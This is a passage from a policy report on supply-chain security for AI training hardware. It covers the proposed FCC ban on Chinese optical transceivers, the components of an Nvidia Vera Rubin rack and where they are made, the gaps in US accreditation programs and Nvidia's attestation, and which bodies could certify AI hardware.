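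These arguments show that Beijing could try to use a transceiver maker and that the maker might find it hard to refuse, but not that anyone has altered a transceiver. An FCC fact sheet from July names transceivers and warns that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute" communications, but it cites no example, according to Quinn. When the FCC listed foreign-made routers, it could cite the Typhoon hacking campaigns as direct evidence, as the law firm WSGR notes. Many of the hacked routers were old American-brand models, but the evidence at least concerned the product that the FCC restricted.

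Quinn goes further and says that nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware. The best-known allegation is Bloomberg's 2018 story about spy chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies. But other cases come close. In 2014 journalists published a leaked document in which a manager at the US National Security Agency described staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the shipments on to the buyers. In 2020 reporters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world.

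Those cases support the officials' general concern that intelligence services exploit suppliers when they can, but they give much less support to a policy based on origin. Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a neutral country, and buyers whose equipment was intercepted in transit could have learned nothing useful from the maker's nationality.

The lack of a published case involving transceivers is also weak evidence that they are safe, because a dormant circuit can escape testing, as the previous section explained, and governments may keep discoveries secret to protect their sources. But it is not evidence for a ban either, since there would also be no published case if every Chinese module were clean.

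### Which origin counts

Even if origin predicts risk, officials have to decide what makes a module Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) notes that the reported plan did not define "Chinese company." Guancha reports that three of Reuters' sources said the FCC intended to bar all new models made in China while exempting many non-Chinese suppliers.

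If the test were the location of the factory, Innolight could pass it by supplying American customers from Thailand and Malaysia. By 2025 its factories outside China could meet US demand on their own, according to the semiconductor trade publication. But those modules could have the same firmware as modules from its Chinese factories, and its executives would still be subject to Chinese law. A test based on ownership would address this but raise other difficulties, such as how to treat Source Photonics, one of the ten largest transceiver makers, which operates from the United States but has Chinese owners.

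The FCC may instead follow its recent practice. In *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects any ban to use the same production-based approach as the entries for drones, routers and inverters. American suppliers also have factories in Asia, so they might need conditional approvals too. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, criticizes the router entry for treating a Netgear router assembled in Vietnam the same as one TP-Link designed in China.

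The right definition depends on the attack. Someone who bribes a worker on the production line needs access to the factory, so its location matters. A government that orders a company to put malicious code in its firmware needs power over the people who write and sign the code, wherever the company assembles its modules. The parts-cost test in the recent entries measures neither the factory's location nor who controls the firmware. Any definition based on the finished module would also reveal little about its signal processor, which may come from a different country.

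### Dependence on Chinese supply

A government can worry about relying on Chinese transceivers even if every one of them is honest. China could restrict exports during a crisis, and data centers would then run short of a part they cannot do without. The evidence for this concern is much stronger than the evidence for spying, because analysts can measure the market:

| What analysts measured | Chinese companies' share |
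|---|---|
| Global market for optical transceivers (Counterpoint Research) | About two-thirds |
| Shipments of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules (Chinese trade publication) | More than 70 percent |
| Manufacturing capacity in 2026 (figure reported by Tom's Hardware) | About 56 percent |
| Data center transceivers, Innolight alone (Counterpoint Research) | About 27 percent |

The figures measure different things, but they all suggest that American companies could not quickly take over the market. The Foundation for American Innovation, in a report cited by Reuters, judged that Coherent and Lumentum have competitive technology but could not make enough modules to replace Chinese suppliers. The Taiwanese report adds that, by Lumentum's account, demand for the chips inside optical modules could grow 85 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, and that leading makers have orders booked into 2028. A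 sudden ban meant to prevent a shortage could therefore cause one.

An FCC optics ban would affect American cloud companies first. Stanciuc (2026) warns in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that they may end up paying for it. Microsoft alone has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to the market intelligence company Cleanview.

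On the other hand, buyers have not diversified despite having had years to do so. The trade publication says that Chinese companies' market share has kept rising since 2020 despite American efforts to build up domestic suppliers, and that foreign suppliers are reluctant to take business with gross margins below 50 percent. If that is right, American companies are unlikely to build much new capacity without some guarantee of orders. A limit on 3.2-terabit modules, announced well in advance, would provide that guarantee. Subsidies or long-term purchase contracts would too, without anyone having to claim that Chinese modules are unsafe.

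A ban on modules would also not cover the basic materials used to make them. The lasers need indium phosphide, which emits light much better than silicon. Quinn finds that Chinese companies dominate module assembly and have an entrenched position in basic materials, but depend on Western companies for important parts in the middle of the supply chain. American-made modules could therefore still depend on Chinese supplies, and China could respond to a ban by restricting them. The Chinese embassy has already promised "all necessary measures" if the United States seriously harms Chinese interests.

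Chinese module makers also depend on the United States, at least for now. About 62 percent of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from the United States, according to Caijing, and Chinese module makers need American signal processors. A Chinese export cutoff would hurt them badly, which makes one less likely in ordinary times, but this deterrent would be weaker in a war.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

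To find out whether origin predicts tampering, laboratories would have to examine Chinese and non-Chinese modules in the same way. They could compare the firmware with each maker's source code and the signal processors with their vendors' designs. An undocumented function that could shut down a link on command would be strong evidence against the maker or one of its suppliers. If undocumented functions appeared equally often in both groups, officials would have a weak basis for restricting only one. If laboratories found nothing in either group, the risk would look smaller, but they could still have missed a dormant circuit.

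Intelligence could matter more than laboratory work, because the main fear is a future order from Beijing. A credible report that Chinese officials had asked a transceiver maker for access would greatly strengthen the case for a ban. US officials could describe such a report in general terms without revealing its source.

Data center operators could settle other points. They could publish whether they encrypt and authenticate the traffic between accelerators. They could also switch off every module from one maker in a test cluster and measure how long training took to recover. Sabotage through transceivers would be a nuisance if recovery took an hour, but if it took months because no other maker had spare modules, the operator would have a serious problem, whether the cause was an implant or an embargo.

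Judging the argument about dependence requires commercial data, such as how many modules non-Chinese companies could deliver each year, at what price, and with how much Chinese indium phosphide. The companies that hold this data have been slow to share it publicly. Quinn found that, as of September 21, no cloud company, switch maker or optics company had filed its own comments on transceivers in the FCC's proceeding on equipment authorization.

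## How far the programs reach into an AI training server

Transceivers are one of many kinds of parts in a training cluster, and the US programs treat the others quite differently. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, its newest system for training and running AI models, is a good test case. It is a rack, or cabinet of servers, whose 72 accelerators work together as a single machine. According to Nvidia, racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by July 2026. Vera Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, is also relevant because Nvidia's suppliers have moved part of its production to Arizona and Texas.

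### What is in the rack

In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, chief executive Jensen Huang says the latest Blackwell system has 1.5 million parts. Wccftech's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* puts Vera Rubin at about a million, though the two counts may follow different rules. Most of these parts, such as screws, capacitors and connectors, cannot run code. The main chips and modules number about a thousand.

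Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the rack module by module. The processors sit in 18 identical trays, and most of the counts below follow from what one tray holds:

| Part | Number per rack | Main suppliers | Place of production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin accelerators | 72 | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | Taiwan |
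| Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | 576 | SK hynix, Samsung | Mainly South Korea |
| Vera host processors | 36 | Nvidia, TSMC | Taiwan |
| Switch chips linking the accelerators | 36 | Nvidia, TSMC | Mainly Taiwan |
| Network cards | 144 | Nvidia, TSMC | Mainly Taiwan |
| Sockets for 800-gigabit transceivers | 144 | Innolight, Coherent and others (modules) | China, Southeast Asia, elsewhere |
| Power and cooling units | Varies | Delta Electronics and others | Several countries |

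Each tray has two main boards, each with two accelerators and one host processor. Smaller modules at the front hold the network cards and transceiver sockets. The tray also has a module for power, one for management and one built around BlueField-4, an Nvidia processor that handles traffic between the rack and the rest of the data center. BlueField-4 comes with its own baseboard management controller, the AST2600, from the Taiwanese company Aspeed.

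Cables were a major cause of assembly failures in Blackwell trays. Nvidia removed them so that the modules plug directly into one another, and says that assembling a tray now takes one minute instead of hours. This makes it equally easy for an inspector to remove a module and X-ray it or for an intruder to swap one.

Buyers can change the rack as well. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the BlueField-4 module with their own design or a cheaper network card, and a certificate for Nvidia's standard tray would not cover the replacement. Otherwise Vera Rubin is more uniform than Blackwell, because Nvidia sells the NVL72 in one configuration and leaves customers less room to alter it. A laboratory therefore needs fewer references for comparison, but an implant in the standard design would reach every customer.

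### From Phoenix to Taiwan to Texas

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced its first Blackwell wafer near Phoenix in October 2025 and now makes them there in volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, the Arizona dies, or pieces of processed silicon, then travel about 7,000 miles to Taiwan to be joined with memory from South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. A Blackwell accelerator consists of two large dies surrounded by eight stacks of memory, all on a sheet of silicon that wires them together. TSMC joins them with a method called CoWoS, and all of its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan.

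Some finished accelerators then go to Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron mounts them on boards at a plant in Fort Worth. The plant opened in July 2026, and Wistron plans to produce tens of thousands of boards a month there. Foxconn, another Taiwanese manufacturer, is building a factory in Houston for tray modules.

So far, less of Rubin is made in the United States. TSMC makes its dies at 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, while the Arizona factory now in operation makes 4 and 5 nm chips. NIST, which runs the federal subsidy program for chip factories, expected TSMC's second Arizona factory to start 3 nm production in 2028. In December 2025 the market research firm TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC was aiming for 2027. On either schedule, the Rubin dies in racks delivered in 2026 come from Taiwan. Wistron's Fort Worth plant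 has a production line for Vera Rubin boards, so final assembly may move to the United States before die production does.

An attacker could target many sites in Nvidia's supply chain. In a May 2026 press release, Nvidia (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on Vera Rubin, and 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Companies including Dell, HPE, Foxconn and Quanta build the finished systems.

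### Each part against each program

The whole rack usually reaches the US market through a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. The chips inside it need no FCC approval of their own, because the FCC considers them only as components of the server.

| Part | Accredited supplier at the needed process size | Maker on a US list | FCC route | What NIST's guidance would have the buyer ask | Inspection without destroying the part |
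|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | No. Rubin needs 3 nm, and accreditation stops at 12 nm | No | Component of the server | How does the maker keep malicious blocks out of the design? | Firmware only |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | No | Component of the server | Which factory made each stack? | Electrical tests, which reveal little about the circuits |
| Advanced packaging | Not for this method | No | None | Who has access to the production line? | X-rays can show an added chip |
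| Server board | Outside DMEA's scope | No | Covered by the server's declaration | Are finished boards ever left unattended? | Yes, by eye and X-ray |
| Baseboard management controller | Suitable foundries exist, but none makes this chip | No | Component of the server | Who can update it, and what can it control? | Firmware, but not circuits |
| Network cards and switches | Probably not | Not Nvidia. Section 889 names Huawei and ZTE | Supplier's declaration | Can anyone service it remotely? | Firmware, but not circuits |
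| Transceivers | Not for the signal processor | Innolight, on a list that restricts only DoD | Usually supplier's declaration, with a ban in draft | Who made the signal processor? | Firmware, but not circuits |
| Power and cooling | Outside DMEA's scope | No | Usually supplier's declaration | Is the controller on a network? | Mostly yes |

The programs' coverage is weakest in the memory and packaging rows. DMEA accredits packaging firms, but none that uses TSMC's method, because TSMC does all of that work in Taiwan. Chu and colleagues think Micron, the only large American maker of high-bandwidth memory, is effectively no longer a contender to supply Rubin. No one makes high-bandwidth memory in the United States. Section 5949's ban names two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, but neither supplies Rubin's high-bandwidth memory. The ban could matter more for the ordinary storage drives that plug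 into each tray, but only when a federal agency is the buyer.

These memory stacks are also attractive targets, because each rests on a logic chip that handles all the data going in and out, including the model's weights. An X-ray could reveal an extra chip in the package, but probably not a logic chip that had been replaced with an altered one of the same size. Taking the stack apart to check would ruin the accelerator.

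The baseboard management controller, by contrast, is well within what accredited foundries can make. The AST2600 is a 28 nm chip, and NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a set of slides by accredited suppliers, shows their processes ranging from 3 micrometers down to 12 nm and lists 10, 7 and 5 nm separately as "state-of-the-art." DoD could therefore order a custom controller from an accredited supplier, although the designers would have to adapt the circuit to that supplier's process. It would cost far more than the commercial chip, but it may be the best place in the rack to spend the money, because an intruder who controls this part can control the server and a laboratory can read its firmware without damaging it.

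The same slides list seven hardware threats, including compromise during "board integration," and claim that trusted suppliers reduce all of them. That claim is too broad for a server, because DMEA does not accredit board assembly.

The FCC's entry on foreign-produced inverters does not apply to a rack's power supplies, because inverters turn direct current into alternating current and power supplies do the opposite. Each Rubin accelerator draws 2,300 watts at its highest setting, so the 72 in a rack need about 166 kilowatts, not counting the rack's other equipment. Someone who controlled the power supplies or the cooling could shut the rack down or damage it without getting past any encryption.

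Only one of the rack's usual suppliers, a transceiver maker, is on the lists. Operators can limit a transceiver's access to data more easily than any other part's, by encrypting the traffic. Nvidia has begun selling network switches with the optics built into the same package as the switch chip, and CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle are among the first to adopt them. Chu and colleagues expect switches with pluggable modules to remain more common. Operators that switch to built-in optics will no longer be able to remove a suspect module or buy the next one from another supplier.

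NIST's guidance has a question for every row, because questions are easy to ask. Good answers about 350 factories are harder to get, and most buyers deal with Nvidia or a server company that would have to pass the questions on. A bill of materials for the rack is at least feasible, since SemiAnalysis sells one, based on its own estimates, to investors and others who want to know which vendors will profit. A security reviewer would need one from the manufacturer, with serial numbers and a record of who handled each part.

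The FCC's component rule covers less of the rack than its wording suggests. Huawei's entry concerns telecommunications equipment, so lawyers could dispute whether the rule bars a Huawei chip from a server built for calculation. According to Legal 500, the rule also does not cover the makers of products that the FCC lists by place of production. If the agency listed foreign-produced transceivers by place of production, a server with one already installed would not violate the component rule.

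### Arizona wafers and foreign packaging

Nvidia has made progress in Arizona. American inspectors can visit the Phoenix factory, its workers are subject to US law, and a war over Taiwan would not stop production of the dies. Does this also protect the accelerators from tampering?

Fabricating wafers in the United States protects only one stage of production. That stage is among those Victoria Coleman's panel worried about least, and the panel was much more concerned about packaging. Sending wafers to Taiwan for packaging and shipping the accelerators back also creates custody problems that a single site would not have, because somebody must account for every wafer and accelerator in transit.

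American fabrication does make it easier to detect a substituted die. TSMC or Nvidia could record the electrical fingerprint of each die in Phoenix before shipping it, and a laboratory in Texas could check the die against that record after the accelerator returned. The comparison would not detect a change to the memory or an extra chip in the package.

Several companies are building packaging plants in the United States, but none of the main ones will start production before 2028. The American packaging company Amkor broke ground on a $7 billion campus in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025 and expects to start production there in early 2028. Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia will pay in advance to expand Amkor's American capacity. TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona before 2029, and the Korean memory maker SK hynix plans to produce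 high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in the second half of 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, the first accelerators that never leave the country during production should appear around 2028 or 2029. Even those may depend on Japan and Taiwan for substrates, the layered bases the chips sit on.

A tax credit worth 35 percent of the investment gave these companies a reason to start early, since it excludes projects that begin construction after 2026. Any gap the current plants leave will therefore cost more to fill.

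### Could DMEA accredit a foreign-owned factory?

The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists a GlobalFoundries factory in Essex Junction, Vermont, for mask making, foundry work and other services. GlobalFoundries had owners in the United Arab Emirates at the time, but its proxy board made the accreditation acceptable.

In May 2020 GlobalFoundries (2020) announced that it would bring its factory in Malta, New York, into line with US arms export rules, and DMEA accredited the site three years later. The technology did not have to originate in the United States; the company's 12 nm process descends from one it licensed from Samsung.

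TSMC's Arizona factory would be a harder case than GlobalFoundries, whose owners were financial investors who could hand control to a board and still collect their returns. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and relies on engineers there to keep its American factory working. A proxy board that kept the parent company out of daily decisions might also cut the factory off from those engineers. DMEA could accept a weaker separation, but then it would have to explain how much protection a cleared American manager provides if the instructions for the machines come from abroad.

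TSMC would also need a reason to apply. Commercial customers already want more advanced chips than it can easily supply, and DoD's orders are tiny by comparison. Even if the site were accredited, Nvidia's wafers would go through the Trusted Flow only if Nvidia requested and paid for it.

Intel offers a way around the ownership problem because it is American. In July 2026 it announced the end of a DoD program that had produced prototypes on its most advanced process, 18A (Intel, 2026). It now directs defense customers to the subsidized Secure Enclave program. Intel describes this manufacturing as "trusted" in the announcement but does not mention DMEA accreditation. Intel is also not on Nvidia's list of manufacturing partners. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of Google's own accelerators in 2028, so the first large supply of accelerators packaged by an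 American-owned company may be Google's.

### Commercial chips and custom chips

DoD's accreditation rule does not apply to Rubin, because Nvidia sells it to any customer allowed to buy it. The rule would apply if DoD ordered a custom version, but no accredited foundry could make it. DoD would have to use the exception for another source, most likely TSMC. Changing the commercial status of accelerators would therefore add paperwork without changing the chip.

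An attacker finds it harder to target one customer through commercial chips than through military ones, but this difficulty shrinks as the product gets closer to the buyer. A server company builds racks to fill particular orders, so workers at final assembly may know where each rack is going. Nvidia also publicizes some early deliveries, such as the first rack that Nebius received at its data center in Finland.

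An attacker may not need to target specific buyers, because nearly every Vera Rubin rack goes to a cloud company, a government or an AI developer that an intelligence service would like to reach. Ordinary processors mostly end up in offices and homes, where an implant would be wasted. However, many expert customers run the same Vera Rubin hardware and compare results. This makes a clumsy implant more likely to be found, but a dormant one could still escape them.

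### Who holds the attestation keys

Nvidia offers its own answer to these gaps, saying that Vera Rubin has "hardware-level attestation to ensure the system is tamper-proof." This is a strong promise that Nvidia would be embarrassed to break, and the attestation would cover every rack instead of a sample.

Nvidia gives each accelerator its own secret key during production, issues the certificate that ties the key to the company, and publishes the approved firmware measurements. The resulting attestation reports are valuable in a supply chain with hundreds of factories because anyone who swapped an accelerator in transit or loaded altered firmware would have great difficulty producing a valid one.

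Nvidia's attestation report does not prove that a chip is tamper-proof. The report could still be valid if someone altered the die before Nvidia issued its certificate, added a chip beside it in the package, or stole Nvidia's signing keys, or if a government forced Nvidia to sign malicious firmware. The buyer cannot check with anyone else, because Nvidia designed the chip, wrote the firmware, chose the reference values and vouches for the key. The report gives a buyer who already trusts Nvidia a good defense against everyone else, but it does not show whether Nvidia itself has a problem.

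The promise also doesn't cover the whole rack. Nvidia's description includes only its own host processors, accelerators and the links between them. The controller comes from Aspeed, and the transceivers and power supplies come from other companies. Some of these parts have their own signature checks, using keys that their suppliers hold. An operator who collected every available report would have good evidence about the firmware on Nvidia's chips but incomplete evidence about the other parts.

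### Where the gaps are largest

The largest gap is in memory and advanced packaging, where an attacker would have access to the most valuable parts of the rack at a stage that no US program inspects. The lists name none of the companies involved, and the buyer cannot inspect a finished package without destroying the accelerator. Nvidia's attestation offers little help, because the package can contain a component that does not take part in attestation. New plants in Arizona and Indiana may bring this work within reach of American inspectors from 2028, but DMEA's existing rules would still not require Nvidia to use accredited plants.

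The gap around management, power and cooling controllers would be much easier to close. Technicians can already open these devices and read their firmware, in every rack if necessary. The programs do not require this, even though a few of these controllers could disable a whole rack.

The remaining weakness is chain of custody. No US rule requires anyone to keep a single record that tracks a commercial accelerator from Phoenix to Taiwan, then to a board factory in Texas and into the data center. Nvidia may have most of that information, but a buyer would have to persuade the company to share it.

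## Who could issue a certificate for AI hardware

A large buyer might persuade Nvidia to share its custody records, but an outsider who wants to know whether someone else's cluster is compromised must rely on a certifier. An AI developer wants a certifier that understands the hardware and keeps its cluster's details secret. The developer's critics want one that the developer cannot pressure. A foreign government, perhaps one negotiating limits on AI training, wants one that is independent of the US government.

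### The drones that DoD has cleared

A product can be absent from the Covered List because officials never looked at it, whereas DoD's Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) Cleared List names drones that have passed a check. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a DoD office that brings in commercial technology, started the list in 2020 with five drones. Congress had restricted DoD's use of Chinese drones and components but, according to *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026), a guide from the trade site DroneXL, had not set up an agency to certify compliance. Manufacturers declared that they complied, and DoD decided to check their claims.

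A manufacturer can get a drone onto the Blue UAS List through a DoD sponsor, through a competition or by hiring a private assessor. Hiring an assessor is now the usual route. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) took over the list in December 2025. Under its process, the manufacturer submits a checklist and hires a "Recognized Assessor," who evaluates the company and product and files a report (Kaneshiro, 2026, *DCMA accelerates Blue List process*). Defense Daily's *Drone Assessors Selected To Help DIU Speed Inclusion On Blue UAS List* names the first six assessors.

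Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors* describes what DIU expected of the assessors before they started work. They would investigate who owned the drone company, take drones apart to trace the critical electronics, and try to hack the system. DIU would give every assessor the same playbook and make the final decision itself. One assessor, SpiderOak, brought in a partner for reverse engineering and attacks on the hardware, according to Intelligence Community News' *SpiderOak now a DIU Blue UAS assessor*.

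The teardown goes further than anything Section 889 or FCC authorization requires, but its main purpose is to identify who made the parts. The break-in tests might expose an implant by chance. A listing covers a model in a particular configuration, so an agency cannot assume that anyone examined the individual drone it received. According to DroneXL, if the agency adds a different radio or loads different firmware, the drone falls outside the listing until somebody reassesses the change.

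By November 2025 the list had included more than 39 systems and 165 components, and DIU had added 81 companies, according to DIU (2025). DroneXL puts the number of drones above 50 by early 2026. These figures leave out the number of applicants that failed, which would help show how demanding the checks are. *DCMA conducts interagency Small Unmanned Aerial Systems, Blue List training* (Kaneshiro, 2026) quotes a DCMA specialist as saying that the time to get on the list has fallen from months to "as little as days." A few days is very little time for a teardown and a serious hacking attempt, though the figure may cover only the government's share of the work.

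Products also drop off the list for reasons unrelated to security. In one week in March 2025, eight companies left the list and three joined, reducing it from 15 vendors to 10. DroneXL attributes this to a routine refresh and says nothing was wrong with the hardware. One of the eight returned within six months. Absence from a positive list therefore doesn't show that a product is dangerous.

### How the FCC came to rely on the list

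In January 2026, weeks after the FCC put foreign-made drones on the Covered List, DoD cleared everything on the Blue UAS list until January 1, 2027. In July it extended the exemption by a year, according to the FCC. The July notice also removed the December 2026 end date from the conditional approvals of individual foreign-made drones. These approvals now last as long as the manufacturer keeps to its plan to move production to the United States, subject to further vetting.

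DoD built the Blue UAS list to guide its own purchases, and the list now also helps decide which drones anyone in the country can buy. The FCC's entry treats motors and batteries as critical components, as Mondaq's *FCC Adds Drones To The Covered List* explains, but the original Blue UAS checks did not cover where those parts came from. DroneXL says some cleared drones contain Chinese motors and batteries. The FCC also exempts drones that meet the Buy American test for domestic products, so a manufacturer can avoid the Blue UAS checks by buying enough American parts.

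Others also rely on the list. Some federal and state grants for police and fire departments require or favor listed drones. According to DCMA, staff who control the flying range on one military base allow only listed drones to fly. Busy officials will probably treat any certificate for AI hardware the same way, as a yes or a no, regardless of its detailed terms.

A positive list can include only products that an assessor has examined, so it grows only as fast as its assessors can work. An exclusion list covers a whole market at once and costs the government little. Checking a few dozen drones is also far easier than checking a Vera Rubin rack.

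### The candidates

DMEA has the most experience judging chip factories, but it accredits only suppliers that apply, and none of those suppliers can make a leading accelerator. Its mandate is to serve DoD. A commercial AI developer could cite a supplier's accreditation, but DMEA has no program for certifying the developer's cluster.

NSA probably has the deepest technical knowledge of implants, since it defends against them and uses them. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified program lists commercial products that agencies can combine to protect classified data, using two independent layers of encryption so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. That precaution would also suit a cluster whose owner cannot be sure of any single part. But the list covers products such as encryption gateways and secure drives, not AI accelerators.

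NSA generally lists a product only after it passes an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of information technology. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA runs, oversees the evaluations. A document called a protection profile sets the requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall. The manufacturer hires an approved private laboratory to test its product against the profile, and NIAP reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

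Common Criteria is the only candidate whose certificates more than 30 countries have agreed to recognize from one another, at least for the less demanding evaluations, though China is not among them. Someone would also have to write a protection profile for accelerators. The usual test checks whether a product's documented security functions work, so a laboratory could confirm that they all do without finding an undocumented one.

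However, Common Criteria evaluations have covered advanced factories. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has issued site certificates to TSMC factories that make security chips for products such as bank cards. TSMC is therefore willing to admit outside evaluators when enough customers want it, though it has not sought DMEA's accreditation. The evaluators inspect how designs and chips are protected during production, which is close to what DMEA looks for.

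NIST mainly writes standards, but it does issue certificates for encryption modules. It validates them with its Canadian partner, based on tests by private laboratories, and manufacturers have sometimes waited more than a year for the result. NIST's newer Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on AI models. Its assignments include testing models for national security risks and evaluating American and foreign systems, according to the House Science Committee (2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows. Either body could write a good test, but neither seems to have the right to enter factories.

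Private assessors could handle a larger volume of work. DoD's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification assigns assessors by risk. Contractors assess themselves at the lowest level, and a middle level allows either a self-assessment or one by a private firm, according to Coalfire Federal (2024). Only a government team within DCMA can assess the top level, and it also assesses the private firms. Slides from DCMA (2021) list scans and penetration tests among the things the government team does not do. All of these assessors examine how a contractor protects information, so the drone assessors are a better model for hardware.

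| Candidate | Existing mandate | Technical strength | Access to factories | Main doubt about independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMEA | Suppliers of custom military chips | Inspecting sites and procedures | Suppliers that apply | DoD also buys from them | About 80 suppliers |
| NSA | Products for classified systems | Implants and encryption | Depends on the manufacturer | It also spies on foreign governments | A few product types |
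| NIAP | Common Criteria certificates | Testing documented functions | Not part of the usual evaluation | NSA runs it | One model at a time |
| NIST and CAISI | Standards, encryption modules, AI models | Measurement and test methods | None of their own | They also promote American AI | Guidance can reach everyone |
| Private assessors | Whatever a program assigns them | Varies by firm | If the client agrees | The client pays them | Can grow with demand |

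NIAP's division of labor looks the most promising. A public body sets requirements, private laboratories do the testing, and officials review the laboratories' work. Its weakness is that NSA runs the program, which will alarm foreign ministries even though it reassures defense contractors. NIST could take that role with less controversy if Congress gave it the money and staff.

### The standards Washington has started to write

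Any certifier needs a standard to certify against. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for new technical standards for high-security data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). It assigns this work to NIST together with DoD and the intelligence agencies, so several of the agencies writing the standard are also candidates to enforce it. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act gives DoD a related task, but that framework is for DoD's own suppliers.

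A year later, NIST held a two-day online workshop with CAISI and DoD's supercomputing program. The agenda included supply chain security, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. Days later, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and took comments until September 25.

In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson warn that governments and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network gear to install backdoors or enable sabotage, and they describe the supply chain for AI hardware as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured." They count threats to firmware among the most significant and discuss baseboard management controllers at some length. They also cover silent errors in arithmetic, which they attribute to defective chips that manufacturing tests missed.

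But the draft covers only the computing environment, meaning how a data center controls access, runs its workloads and stores its data. Guo and Tomlinson leave the supply chain, along with buildings, power, cooling and staff, to a separate initiative. NIST has therefore yet to publish the part of the standard that a hardware certificate needs most. The draft is also voluntary, though the law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the government may add the final version to its purchasing requirements, as it did with earlier NIST publications.

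NIST has a parallel effort on chips. In January 2026 it brought together people from industry, universities and government to discuss security standards for hardware. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists their priorities, which included several tiers of assurance, cryptographic identities for parts, records of provenance, and purchasing rules that would give manufacturers a reason to take part. They also named AI hardware among the technologies that need guidance. These are the right elements, but so far they are only proposals.

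### Can a government certify its own country's chips?

The case for a government certifier is fairly strong. A government can draw on secret intelligence and punish a supplier that lies. It also has good reason to be honest with its own users, because American soldiers and officials rely on the same commercial chips as everyone else. The NSA sometimes puts defense ahead of spying. In January 2020, for example, it told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw that it could have kept for its own use.

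A foreign buyer would find it harder to forget the leaked account of NSA staff planting implants in intercepted shipments. An NSA certificate might be excellent evidence that no other country had tampered with a server but worthless as evidence that NSA itself hadn't.

NIST's work with NSA has also hurt its reputation. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon noticed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the generator could have kept a way to predict its output. After leaked documents in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, NIST told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. NIST's openness about the problem helped repair its reputation, but a foreign government would still want to check its work.

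In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. China might consider a location check required by US law to be a backdoor, even if the US considers it a feature, so the two governments would need to agree on what counts as a backdoor before any certificate could satisfy both. China is also unlikely to see CAISI as neutral, since the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs it to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

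The US government's financial interests could also make its certificates harder to trust. It owns about 10 percent of Intel, which makes server processors and hopes to manufacture chips for other companies. The government described the stake as passive when it bought in and took no seat on the board, and certifying a bad Intel chip would hurt DoD before anybody else. Those are reasonable responses to the concern, but a certificate would help Intel win customers. If officials approved an Intel factory and rejected one owned by TSMC or Samsung, outsiders could not easily tell whether they had done so for security reasons.

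American AI developers might also hesitate to let DoD decide whether their clusters are trustworthy, because DoD designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over contract terms.

Private certifiers have this problem too, because a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one. DIU required its drone assessors to avoid financial interests that might bias them, yet it chose the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), which describes itself as the world's leading trade association in the field (AUVSI, 2022). Drones that pass the association's certification go onto the Blue UAS list automatically, according to DRONELIFE. The association may well do careful work, but it represents the industry whose products it assesses.

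Arms control offers a partial solution for governments that distrust each other. In exercises on verifying the dismantling of warheads, Britain and Norway explored having inspectors pick at random between identical pieces of equipment, using one for the inspection and examining another. The host would not know in advance which one the inspectors would take apart. Similarly, an American laboratory and a foreign one could each choose AI accelerators from a delivery and test them separately, so that neither would have to believe the other's report.

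### A scheme that combines the methods

No single method covers the whole route from design to data center, but their weaknesses differ, so a certifier could use several together:

1. **Accredited sites.** Inspectors approve the plants where tampering would be easiest or most damaging, especially those that package accelerators, assemble boards and load firmware.
2. **Recorded custody.** Each plant and shipper signs for every accelerator and board by serial number. The buyer compares the record with what arrives.
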